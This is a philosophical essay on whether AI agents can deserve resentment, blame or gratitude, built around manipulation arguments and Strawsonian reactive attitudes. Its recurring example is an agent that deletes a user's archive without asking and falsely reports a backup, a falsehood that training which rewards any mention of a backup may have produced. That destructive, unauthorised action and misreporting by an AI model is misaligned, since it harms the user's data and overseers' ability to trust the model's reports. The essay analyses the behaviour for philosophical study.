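Step (1) relies on our reaction to the story. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's reactions to such cases don't support the argument.

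### An AI agent in Plum's place

We can give the agent that deleted the archive four histories like Plum's.

| Case | What happened to Plum | What happened to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button before he reasons | An engineer alters values in the network just before the deletion |
| 2 | Neuroscientists program him from the start | Developers train it to clear disks whatever the user would lose |
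| 3 | His community trains him to be egoistic | Developers reward fast work, and it comes to neglect users' files |
| 4 | Ordinary causes make him egoistic | It picks up the same neglect from writing that nobody chose for that purpose |

Most real training probably falls between Cases 2 and 4. Developers have more control than Plum's community in that they choose the objective, test the result on as many tasks as they like, and can discard a version and train another. Robert Kane calls this sort of control "covert nonconstraining control", in which the controlled person does what he wants, but someone else has arranged for him to want it.

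The comparison is also weaker because developers rarely choose the particular act. Diana planned what Ernie would do, but the developers had never heard of the user or her archive. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, thinks this makes little difference. Courtenage imagines a manipulator who leaves a man unable to form any intention except to harm one of two people. The man can choose which, but he is not responsible, because the manipulator has decided what he is able to intend. This case fits an agent whose developers gave it the goal of clearing disks whatever the consequences and left it to pick the folders, but not one whose developers wanted it to protect users' files and failed.

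An AI agent's initial training also doesn't replace the values of an earlier agent. Mele's Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erase her values in her sleep and give her those of Chuck, a killer who deliberately cultivated his own cruelty. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour and does so. A language model starts as a network of more or less random numbers, so its initial training doesn't erase a kinder character. A later update can come closer to Sally's case. Suppose an agent has asked before every deletion for months, but stops asking after its developers retrain it to interrupt users less. It is unclear whether this is still the same agent, though De Marco and Cyr mention that philosophers sometimes raise that worry even about people like Sally.

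Sampling noise doesn't remove the excuse. In another of Mele's stories, someone manipulates Paru much as the psychologists manipulated Sally, but Paru's universe isn't deterministic. Until she decides, she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or lose consciousness. She has alternatives even on the unconditional reading, yet many people would still excuse her. Courtenage adds that a machine's use of random numbers is part of its design. A person who rolls a die to decide whether to harm someone has chosen to act on the result, but the archive agent never chose to act on its sampler's output.

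### Accepting that manipulated agents are responsible

McKenna accepts that Pereboom's cases don't differ in any relevant way, but argues from Case 4 back to Case 1. Someone with an open mind has no decisive reason to say that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, so she should keep an open mind about Case 1 as well. McKenna supports this with the example of new parents and religious converts, some of whom say they changed suddenly without foreseeing or controlling it. He also thinks that a manipulated person is responsible for fewer things than the rest of us, because she isn't responsible for the character she acts from.

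On this view, training is no excuse. The archive agent would be as responsible for the deletion as its present capacities allow, though not for having the goal that led to it. Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets every compatibilist condition, but nobody has shown that an AI agent does, so this view doesn't establish that the agent is responsible.

McKenna advises other compatibilists against looking for a difference between Plum and ordinary people, because an opponent can probably write a new story in which Plum meets whatever condition they say he fails to meet. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, observe a similar pattern in robotics. When philosophers name a capacity that robots lack, roboticists tend to reply that they can build it into the next generation.

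One compromise is that manipulation reduces blame without removing it. De Marco and Cyr report a proposal of this kind, on which Plum deserves less blame in Case 1 because doing the right thing is harder for him than for most people, in that he would refrain from killing in only a small proportion of similar situations. By this measure, the archive agent deserves less blame if training raised its probability of deleting the files from 0.7 to 0.99. But Chuck would rarely refrain from killing either, and few people would blame him less for that, since he made himself cruel. So blame seems to depend on how the right act became so hard.

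### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Fischer thinks history matters, but not in every case. As Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, explains, Fischer excuses Plum in Case 1, where the manipulation is direct, but not in Case 2, where it is confined to the start of his life. Fischer relies on his and Ravizza's ownership condition, that an agent must have taken responsibility for the process that leads to her act. Taking responsibility has three parts:

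- She sees herself as the source of her behaviour and knows that her choices affect the world.
- She accepts that others may fairly respond to how she acts with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.
- She bases this view of herself on suitable evidence.

Children usually meet these conditions gradually, as adults praise and scold them. They don't have to meet them again before every act, because they take responsibility for a kind of process, such as ordinary deliberation, and for whatever it leads them to do. Plum has never taken responsibility for reasoning that starts when someone else presses a button. But if neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life, he has grown up with one way of reasoning and can make it his own, as other people do.

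In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), Buckareff argues that direct manipulation undermines a person's ability to act intentionally at all, which is another way to separate Case 1 from ordinary determinism. If so, an engineer who altered an agent's network mid-task might be the only one who deleted anything.

If Fischer is right, an AI agent can be responsible despite its training, but only if it has taken responsibility for how it works. A confession like the one Cursor's agent produced after deleting PocketOS's database isn't enough to show this, since a model may have learned to confess whenever someone is angry. We could test for that by telling an agent about a deletion by another program and seeing whether it confesses to that too. An agent would provide better evidence if it reliably identified which results came from its own acts, reported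 its mistakes before anyone noticed them, and then took more care in similar cases.

Even that behaviour might not meet the third condition. Developers could train a model to write "I take full responsibility" because users like to read it, and the sentence would then be evidence only of what scored well in training. The evidence requirement is meant to exclude attitudes that someone has merely implanted. Correcting an agent's real mistakes, so that it connects its acts with the losses they cause, looks more like a child's moral education than training it on scripted apologies does. An agent that keeps records of its past work also has more evidence about itself than one that starts each session with none.

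If an agent must accept that it is a fair target of blame in order to be responsible, developers could exempt an AI agent by training it never to accept this. It would be odd if developers could decide in this way whether a user's resentment was justified.

### Hakli and Mäkelä on robots' histories

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä hold that robots can't be responsible because they are products of engineering. In their 2016 paper, they argue that even if engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values, such robots might still not be responsible, because it matters how an agent got these capacities.

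In an example from Mele, Ann loves philosophy and works at it twelve hours a day, while her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a broader one. Their dean hires brainwashers to instill Ann's values in Beth. Beth now enjoys long days at the office and approves of them on reflection, just as Ann does, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous.

Unlike Beth, a robot had no earlier values to lose. Hakli and Mäkelä respond with Mele's idea that values can be compelled from the start. Roughly, a value is compelled if an agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange this herself. A devil might create someone with such values. Similarly, a robot needs some goal before it can learn anything, such as a reward function to maximise. The robot's makers supply this goal, and the robot can't discard it. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that this undermines the robot's responsibility for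 whatever it does because of the goal.

Agents built on language models don't fit this description exactly, because the reward is usually absent once training ends. The tendencies the reward produced remain, and the agent can't easily discard them because its weights are fixed. At most, it can write itself a note to ask before deleting, which may help while the note stays in its context.

Hakli and Mäkelä answer the objection that genes and upbringing shape people too by arguing that what matters is the kind of influence. They describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he questions his goals, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can imagine a robot doing the same.

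The son discards many of the values he grew up with, but presumably not all of them. He judges his killing by other concerns he didn't choose either, perhaps a horror of suffering. Babies are born with hunger, fear and a need for affection, and nobody gets rid of these completely. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that compulsion needn't come from another agent, so on their view it doesn't matter that nobody designed these drives. If one unchosen and permanent value were enough to excuse an agent, it would excuse everyone.

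A more modest version of their argument is that an agent's history may excuse it when the agent could not have reconsidered the particular value that led to the act. Many people could reconsider the ambitions their parents gave them, even though they could never stop minding pain. The no-questions agent couldn't come to care about asking, so its history would excuse it. An agent that had learned to favour free space wouldn't be excused if it could give a user's files more weight after thinking about what the user would lose. We would have to examine each agent, and couldn't excuse them all just because somebody made them.

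### Courtenage on strong and weak design

Courtenage reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a design is for. People build a machine to achieve their goals, and its design has to assure them that it will. Courtenage infers that the design must determine what the machine wants as well as what it can do, so the machine is like a person under permanent covert manipulation. Companies also have designs, such as founding documents and policies, but Courtenage thinks they can be responsible because their human members have wills that the design doesn't control, and manipulation excuses only if it is total.

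According to Courtenage, being able to rewrite its own goals doesn't make a machine responsible, because it evaluates them by standards that came from its original design. But the standards by which the soldier's son rejected his father's values also came from somewhere. If the origin of its standards excuses the machine, we need to know why the origin of his doesn't excuse him.

Courtenage's best answer is that influence comes in degrees. Teachers influence us, but usually weakly enough to leave us responsible for our lives. A machine might likewise be responsible if its design influenced it weakly enough. Courtenage's example is a robot with the general goal of making people happy, which has to learn from happy people what that involves. Courtenage doesn't say where the threshold lies and admits that even the terms for defining it are unclear.

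Some parts of a language model's training determine its behavior more closely than others. Pretraining is a little like growing up in a culture, because much of the text the model learns from was written by people who had no plans for it. Reinforcement learning can be much narrower, though this depends on the reward. Rewarding an agent for every gigabyte it clears specifies its behavior closely, while rewarding it for serving users well leaves more for it to work out. But an agent isn't free just because it turns out differently from what its developers wanted, since their failure to control it may not have given it any control over itself.

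### Training and upbringing

Parents also choose goals for their children, reward and punish them, and watch the results. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer supposes that an ordinary couple conceive Ernie because they want him to perform a certain act thirty years later. He thinks their intention doesn't affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible for the act. That seems right, and it suggests we can't excuse an AI agent simply because its developers had plans for it.

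The better reason to treat training differently from upbringing is how much control it can involve. Parents can't return a child to the age of five and adjust the punishments until the adult behaves as they want, but developers can do something like this with a model. Children also meet friends, teachers and books that their parents didn't choose, and good parents explain their reasons and expect a child to reject some of them. A community that prevented all this would raise children much as Plum's does in Case 3, and we would hesitate to blame the children for the values it gave them. Training is close to this indoctrination when it rewards one conclusion whatever the reasons, and closer to an ordinary education when it leaves an agent able to weigh reasons its developers never considered.

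### Intended and accidental results

Either of two training histories could lie behind the deleted archive. In one, the company wants disks cleared, rewards reassuring messages whether or not they are true, sees in tests that the agent lies about backups, and releases it anyway. In the other, the company wants users' files kept safe, but its scoring procedure checks only whether the agent's report mentions a backup. Training then rewards the agent for reporting backups that don't exist, although nobody wanted this.

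Some compatibilists excuse manipulated people because of their relation to the manipulator, and would therefore excuse the agent more readily in the intended version. Others ask whether the change bypassed the person's capacities for control over her mental life, which include the capacity to assess and endorse her values, according to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. A variation on Sally's story tests these views: Natalie is just as kind until an electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight, and then she kills her neighbour. If we excuse her as well, the excuse doesn't depend on a manipulator. Xiaofei Liu argues that such cases favour views that focus on the manipulator, but De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, concludes that they give defenders of the bypassing view no reason to abandon it.

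On the bypassing view, the archive agent is no more to blame if its dishonesty was an accident than if the company intended it. In both cases, reinforcement learning changes the model even if the model would have written, when asked, that the result was wrong. The excuse is only as strong as the evidence that the agent couldn't have reconsidered.

Training may also have aimed at stopping the payment, if the developers used examples of fraud to teach the agent to hold suspicious payments. Or stopping it may have been a by-product of training the agent to look after users' interests in general. Mele has a story for this too, in which psychologists give Chuck Sally's values and he begins to do kind things he would never have considered. Many people think he deserves no credit, but De Marco and Cyr cite philosophers, including Dana Nelkin, who think he does, because he does the right thing for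 the right reasons. On that view, the same training could excuse an agent for the deletion without taking away its credit for stopping the payment. An agent that merely matched the payment to a pattern would get no credit on either view.

### The developer's share

The developers can be to blame whether or not the agent is. Blaming one doesn't require blaming the other less, and De Marco and Cyr report the suggestion that people sometimes wrongly infer from a manipulator's guilt that the victim is innocent. The company is to blame for what happened to the user's archive if it intended its agent to clear disks and mislead users. In that case the agent is also to blame, but only if it has the capacities that responsibility requires and could have reconsidered its goal.

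If the result was accidental, the company's blame depends on what it could have foreseen and prevented. False reports are foreseeable when the scoring procedure never checks whether a backup exists, so failing to look for them would be negligent. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a worry about "responsibility gaps". Responsibility traditionally requires control and knowledge, and the makers of a learning system may have too little of either, because its behaviour can surprise them. But a company that knows it can't predict its agent can still require permission for deletions, keep copies of deleted files, or delay the release. If the company has taken every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame, although it may still owe the user compensation. Hakli and Mäkelä wouldn't hold the agent even partly responsible, since they argue that only something that can be a moral agent can bear any responsibility.

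Courtenage leaves open who is responsible when a machine does harm. If companies can be responsible, as Courtenage believes, the user can direct her resentment at the company itself. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a group can be responsible in its own right, so on their view she should look for the people who approved the scoring procedure or ignored the tests.

Even if the agent is blameworthy, its developers may be badly placed to blame it. Patrick Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill someone in it. It would be very strange for God to blame Ernie. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy, but others reply that the blame is strange because God was involved, which needn't stop anyone else from blaming Ernie. Similarly, a company that trained its agent to clear disks at any cost could hardly blame it for doing so, even if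 the user could.

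## What makes resentment or gratitude fitting

Whether or not the company can blame its agent, the user still has to decide whether she can rightly resent it. Strawson observed that we demand some degree of goodwill or regard from each other, and resent those who seem to show us less. He asked what makes people give up resentment, and answered that we stop if we learn that the act showed no lack of regard after all, or that the person isn't someone we can make this demand of.

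### Excuses and exemptions

Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" are excuses. When we accept an excuse, we still see the person as fully responsible in general, and think only that this injury was consistent with his having the right attitude. When we accept an exemption, such as "He's only a child", we see the person himself differently and suspend the whole range of reactive attitudes. Some exemptions are temporary. We may say that a man under great strain wasn't himself, and resent him less.

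Other feelings remain when resentment goes away. Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* contrasts resentment and gratitude with frustration, disappointment and relief, which don't depend on anyone's will. The user could feel the last three about a disk.

Either kind of plea could apply to the deleted archive. Suppose the backup program had failed but reported success. The agent would then have had good reason to believe the falsehood it passed on, and would have deleted files it thought were safe. "It didn't know" would be a good excuse. If the agent had never tried to make a backup, that excuse wouldn't apply, and anyone defending the agent would have to argue that we can't hold it to a demand for honesty at all.

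Strawson listed "They left him no alternative" among the excuses. It concerns the person's will, because it implies that he caused the injury reluctantly and for reasons that justified it. An AI agent would have this excuse if it deleted a user's old files because a full disk was about to corrupt the user's current work and it could not ask the user first because its messaging tool was broken.

Determinism rules out alternatives, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's attitude towards the user was good or bad. If training, inputs and noise fixed the deletion, they also fixed that attitude, which could have been either. Determinism also doesn't put anyone in the position of a small child, who is exempt from resentment. Strawson concluded that determinism gives us no reason to suspend attitudes like resentment and gratitude, but De Mesel describes Rajendra Prasad's objection that a lack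 of alternatives might make resentment inappropriate directly, without first supplying an excuse or an exemption.

Strawson conceded this in 1995. He took "could have acted otherwise" to require freedom from compulsion and from obstacles such as a lack of means. Ideally, it also requires that the person knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light of his beliefs and his attitudes, including moral ones. The archive agent had a working messaging tool and time to use it. It is less clear whether it met the conditions about knowledge, awareness and choice, which concern what sort of agent it is. For AI agents, then, a lack of alternatives matters less as an excuse than as a possible sign of something that would exempt them. The no-questions agent's inability to ask may show that it can't respond to a demand for regard, though it doesn't show that the agent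 meant well.

Strawson also argued that no general thesis could give us reason to abandon the reactive attitudes altogether. According to Hieronymi, some readers think he meant that we are psychologically incapable of abandoning them, and others that we can't criticise a whole practice using notions that the practice itself supplies. Neither argument rules out giving up resentment of AI agents, because someone who stopped resenting every AI agent could still resent her colleagues, and we already exempt whole kinds of creature, such as frogs.

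### Understanding a moral demand

In *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), Gary Watson held that resentment is a rudimentary form of communication, because it addresses a demand to someone. It makes no sense to address a demand to a party that can't understand it, which explains why we exempt very young children. The demand needn't reach anyone, since people resent the dead, who can't hear them but could have understood the demand when they did the harm.

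AI agents can usually answer a complaint aptly. If a user writes that she has lost the only photographs of her father, the agent may produce an apology that explains why such a loss matters. In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) use this kind of fluency to answer a worry close to Watson's, that AI systems can't express moral meaning through their acts because they don't understand why anyone merits consideration. Michael McKenna, who introduced the idea of moral meaning, models it on the meaning of speech. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already converse intelligibly about almost anything, so by McKenna's analogy such a system might be able to express moral meaning too.

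This reply relies too heavily on the analogy. An agent could write an excellent essay on honesty and keep reporting backups it never made. Keshet gives the example of a model that says in one context that people ought to keep their promises, justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but they usually feel some pressure to give up one of the claims when someone points out the contradiction.

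A better test is what the agent does after a complaint. Suppose the user shows it that she lost her archive because it falsely reported making a backup. If the agent also stops claiming to have sent invoices that it hasn't sent, it has understood what was wrong with the report and not just learned to avoid the word "backup". The experiments on moral reasons give mixed evidence that models generalize in this way, and most of them tested what models advise rather than what they do.

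### Awareness of an act as one's own

An agent that understands the demand must also recognise that it is the one breaking it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think this condition, rather than control, is the main obstacle to treating AI systems as responsible. They start from a widely accepted list of what a responsible wrongdoer must be aware of: what she is doing, that it is wrong, its likely consequences, and at least one permissible alternative. They see no difficulty in principle with the last three. For example, a program can predict the results of selling a share, and a system can learn which acts are wrong in which circumstances.

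They also deny that the awareness has to involve any feeling. A driver who gets home while thinking about something else has used information about the other cars without attending to it, and we would still blame her for a crash. The information only has to be easy for her to retrieve and help guide what she does.

Awareness of the act itself is harder to account for. In their example, Marta believes that people with COVID-19 should stay at home. She takes a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. Her nose changes colour, but she can't see this in the poor light, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If she doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong but not that she herself is, and we wouldn't hold her responsible.

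Philosophers call the thought she lacks first-personal, or *de se*. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt an argument of David Lewis's to show that impersonal information can't supply it. They imagine that the robots C3PO and R2D2 both know every impersonal fact about their surroundings, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. Each robot could know all this without knowing which of the two it is.

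AI agents can easily end up in Marta's position. Several might work on one disk and write to a shared log, where one agent reads "Agent 4 deleted the archive". It may know that the deletion was wrong without recognizing the deletion as its own action. The developer can add "You are Agent 4" to its context, but Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller don't think a name or tag is enough.

They describe two kinds of theory about what first-person thought depends on. According to the first, it depends on conscious experience, in which case we can't tell whether an AI agent has first-person thought. According to the second, which Sebastián has defended elsewhere, it depends on the role certain states play in keeping a system going, as an animal's states help keep the animal alive. They see no reason why an artificial system couldn't maintain itself this way. However, an agent running on a company's servers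 does little to keep itself going, since the company's staff do most of that work.

Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Ofra Magidor, deny that first-person thoughts are a special kind of thought. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that if this is right, our reluctance to treat AI systems as moral agents is unjustified. That conclusion is a little too strong, since an agent could still fail the other conditions. But the denial is a reason to look at what the thought does for Marta. When she realises that the neighbour means her, she can turn back. An agent that reads the log, cancels its own remaining deletions and starts to restore the files has made a similar connection. But to be responsible for what happened to the archive, it would have needed to make that connection before it deleted the files.

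### Sentience

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms can't be accountable because they feel nothing. She compares them to philosophers' zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experience. On her view, an agent must have felt pain to understand what it is to inflict it. A system without feelings can store a ranked list of "values", but it can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

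The first part of this argument is too strong. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can learn why it is wrong to hurt others. Véliz could reply that they know fear, grief and disappointment, and can work out from these what pain must be like. The argument would then need only a weaker and more plausible condition, that a responsible agent must have experienced some things as good or bad for it. Nobody has shown that any AI agent meets this condition.

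Strawson counted indifference among the attitudes that we resent, and we resent it in those who could have cared. We don't accuse a tile that falls off a roof of disregarding the person it hits. So even if a system that feels nothing might be completely indifferent, that alone would not make resentment fitting. Whether Strawson's account requires sentience therefore depends on what caring involves.

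Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that a functionally sophisticated AI system could be an appropriate object of attitudes such as love even if it were not conscious. Someone who agrees might say that an agent cares about a user's files if it reliably gives them weight when it decides what to do. This covers much of what we want from others. A surgeon who feels nothing in particular during an operation can still show her patient every consideration. Véliz can answer that the surgeon can feel, and that we trust her partly for that reason. Each side can describe the surgeon in a way that supports its own view, and neither has an example of an agent that everyone agrees cares without being able to feel.

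### Commitments of the system's own

Keshet requires an agent to have commitments, by which he means that it must be able to stand behind what it does. A person who deceives someone on purpose has committed herself to a course of action, which she can later justify or repudiate, whereas a person who knocks someone over during an epileptic seizure has not committed herself to anything.

Keshet thinks that commitments require states that mean something to the system itself. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a much colder room is malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks that a language model's output, too, is about something only for the people who use it. On this view, the archive agent's assurance about the backup was a faulty reading rather than a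 lie or even an honest mistake.

Keshet's claim that sampling isn't choosing is only part of his case, because he would still deny that the agent chose under greedy decoding, where nothing is sampled. His conclusion therefore depends on what happens before sampling, when the network makes deleting more probable than asking. He thinks the network is only applying statistical patterns at that point. He thinks this is true even of models that write out several lines of reasoning and compare them, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and don't recognise any of the lines as a reason.

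Many philosophers would reject his account of meaning. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller summarise an alternative from Nicholas Shea. On Shea's account, an internal state represents something if the system uses the state's connection with the world to do a task, and if a stabilising process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has favoured that use. Suppose reinforcement learning rewarded an agent for tracking which folders had backups. The tracking state could then be about the backups, whether or not anyone interpreted it. Keshet's objection that language models learn only how symbols relate to each other is weaker for such an agent, because its commands succeed or fail on real disks.

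Being able to describe a model completely as a mapping from inputs to probabilities also proves little, because a complete description of someone's neurons wouldn't include reasons either. Keshet accepts that a physical process may produce real meaning in humans, so he needs to explain why one network of simple parts can have meaning and another can't.

But an agent can represent a folder correctly without being committed to anything. A commitment to asking before deleting would have to bind the agent even when asking became inconvenient, and the agent would have to treat a lapse as its own failure. We could look for this in an agent that writes that it will always ask, deletes a file anyway under pressure to hurry, and then reports the lapse and undoes it without prompting. Keshet replies to arguments of this kind that having the right functions doesn't make a system's states mean anything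 to it. If so, no behaviour could count as evidence of commitment, and it is hard to see how we know about other people's commitments except by assuming that they are like us inside.

### Kinds of responsibility

A system might be responsible in one sense and not in another. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, draws on Watson and on David Shoemaker, who divide responsibility into kinds. Shoemaker distinguishes three:

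- **Attributability:** the act reflects the agent's character.
- **Answerability:** the act reflects the agent's judgement about reasons, so we can ask why it did this instead of that.
- **Accountability:** the act reflects the agent's regard for others, so we can hold it to account with attitudes such as resentment.

Tigard is interested in how people might hold machines responsible, even machines that fall short of full moral agency. He discusses sanctions that might lead a learning system to behave better, and notes that these are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed human intelligence. He admits that this isn't the robust responsibility we ascribe to each other, and that a justification based on consequences won't satisfy critics.

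The case for holding the agent responsible for deleting the archive is stronger in some senses of responsibility than in others. We can attribute the deletion to the agent in a thin sense if it came from a settled tendency to put free space ahead of people's files, and the user would be right to distrust the agent because of that tendency. Answerability is more doubtful. If she asks why it deleted the files instead of checking with her, the agent will produce an answer, but models' explanations often leave out what actually influenced them. Resentment depends on accountability, and the success of a sanction doesn't show that the agent is accountable.

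### What the attitude is about

*Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses whether anger at a machine is really anger at its designers. If it is, it raises no special puzzle, since designers can be careless or dishonest like anyone else. But the post expresses doubt that our responses are aimed solely at the designers, and even more doubt that emotions aimed at the machine itself are irrational. Someone who resents the agent itself might have in mind its weights, the running copy that deleted her files, or the character it presents.

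The weights are a poor candidate for the agent that carried out the deletion, because the same weights may be serving thousands of other users at the same moment, most of whom have lost nothing. It is reasonable to distrust the weights, since the tendency that led to the deletion lies partly in them, but resenting them for the act is a little like resenting a man's temperament instead of the man.

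The running copy is the weights processing one context. This copy received the user's request, told her the files were safe and issued the command, so it is the best candidate for the agent that acted. It may also have stopped running minutes later. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that an agent can be responsible for an act even if it ceases to exist immediately afterwards, and that continued identity matters mainly for punishment. The short life of a copy therefore doesn't make resentment unfitting, but it can leave the user unable to complain to the copy that acted. If she opens a new session the next day, she is writing to a copy that shares the old one's tendencies but didn't issue the command. Any apology it offers will be for something it learned about from her message. She has more reason to treat an agent as the same wrongdoer if it keeps its memories and goals from one session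 to the next.

The act belongs to the running copy, though most people would probably say they are angry with the character, the courteous assistant with a name. The system may not act as the character's words suggest. If the assistant professes great concern for users' files while the network reliably sacrifices them, resenting the character for its hypocrisy is like resenting an actor for the part he plays. If the professed concern does guide what the system does, a description of the character is a description of how the running copy tends to act.

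### Gratitude and Wolf's asymmetry

Relief is fitting whenever something bad fails to happen, so the user whose money is safe can be relieved whatever the agent's reasons for stopping the payment. Gratitude also depends on the agent's goodwill. She has reason to be grateful if the agent noticed that the account number on a familiar bill had changed and held the payment because she stood to lose money. She has no such reason if it held the payment because the payee was on a list of blocked accounts, or because its training had rewarded it for reducing the bank's losses, in which case her benefit was a side effect.

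None of these versions depends on whether the agent could have let the payment through. On Wolf's view, praise doesn't require that ability, as when we praise someone by saying he couldn't hurt a fly.

In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), Susan Wolf argues that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise doesn't. She holds that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so has exercised that ability, so it makes no difference whether she could also have done something else. Someone who does wrong hasn't exercised it, so to blame him we have to suppose that he had the ability and therefore could have done otherwise. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept a parallel asymmetry about awareness. To be responsible, someone who acts wrongly must have been aware of a permissible alternative, but someone who acts rightly needn't have been aware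 of any.

Suppose, then, that the agent's concern for the user was so strong that it would have held the payment in every run, whatever the noise. On Wolf's view, this is no objection to the user's gratitude. But a simple filter that blocks listed accounts also stops the payment every time, and nobody owes it thanks. Neither the filter nor the agent has an alternative. If they differ, it is because the agent acted for the user's sake, which Wolf's asymmetry can't establish. The asymmetry means that step (2) of the argument against resentment can't be used against gratitude, but it doesn't affect the conditions proposed by Watson, Véliz and Keshet.

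Frankfurt's examples challenge the other half of the asymmetry. The archive agent with a standby program could not have asked, yet the program doesn't seem to excuse it, so perhaps blame doesn't require alternatives either. A defender of Wolf can reply that this agent still had the ability to see the reasons for asking and to act on them, and that the program would only have stopped it from using that ability. This reply saves the asymmetry by relying on a general ability, which is less than incompatibilists require.

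We can be relaxed about thanking machines because misplaced thanks wrong nobody, whereas misplaced blame might, but this doesn't show that the thanks are fitting. Much of what we say to machines when we thank them isn't gratitude anyway. Tigard mentions a feature that Google gave its voice assistant in 2018 to encourage people to be polite to it. A child who learns to say "please" to a voice assistant is practising her manners, not expressing gratitude.

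### How people respond to AI systems

Experimenters have mostly studied blame, usually by asking people about imaginary cases. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) described a possible attack on a terrorist compound that would put a child at risk. An AI system, an autonomous drone or a human pilot had to decide whether to attack. Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51% about the drone, so a large minority declined to treat the machine as something to judge.

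In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they ascribed more responsibility to humans in the senses that concern present and future duties.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) had 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were willing to blame the system, and how much they blamed it depended strongly on whether they thought it knew of the danger. The results also suggested that participants shifted more of the blame from the human user to the system when the system was more sophisticated.

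In a 2007 survey, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller report that people rated robots lowest on experience and in the middle on agency, and credited God with full agency and no experience. They take this as support for the view that responsibility doesn't require feeling. The survey shows that people can think of agency and experience separately, but they may be wrong to do so.

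All four studies predate today's AI agents, so the percentages may have changed a good deal. They also recorded considered judgements about other people's troubles, and someone who has just lost her own files may feel something quite different. The studies provide very little evidence about gratitude.

On some readings of Strawson, responses like these could help settle whether resentment and gratitude are fitting. If to be responsible is to be something that people are disposed to feel resentment and gratitude towards, then a widespread and lasting tendency to resent AI agents would be evidence that they are responsible. Tigard considers the related view that our practice of holding others responsible comes first and explains what being responsible is.

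De Mesel reads Strawson as saying that we have a concept of responsibility because we care so much about the will with which people act. On this reading, our attitudes explain why we have the concept but don't set the conditions for applying it. The conditions are those Strawson listed in 1995, such as knowing what one is doing, and an agent can fail to meet them no matter how many people resent it.

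The fertiliser experiment fits De Mesel's reading better. If people blame a system because they think it knew of a danger, their blame is mistaken when it didn't know, however many people share the mistake. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) adds a reason for particular caution with AI. Our moral responses are often wrong anyway, and companies deliberately design social AI to evoke them by imitating traits that matter to us in people and animals. Users may feel grateful to a product that has no goodwill towards them, because it was carefully designed to make them feel that way.

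Someone who thinks responsibility depends on our responses can reply that only informed responses count. Researchers could therefore improve on these four experiments by telling people who had lost files how the false report came about, for instance that the scoring procedure rewarded any mention of a backup, and asking whether they still resented the agent or resented the company instead. Resentment of the agent that persisted would be stronger evidence that resentment is fitting than their initial anger, though people could still share a mistake, for example about whether the agent feels anything.

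People also need this kind of revision for their own sake. Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that we make sense of an injury partly by adjusting our attitudes as we learn about the motives and character of whoever caused it. AI agents can disrupt this process, and the victim then suffers a second harm because she can't work out what has happened to her. Rebera thinks this can occur whether or not there is anyone to hold responsible. The user who lost her archive may resent the agent, then feel foolish for resenting it, then resent it again when she rereads its message about the backup.
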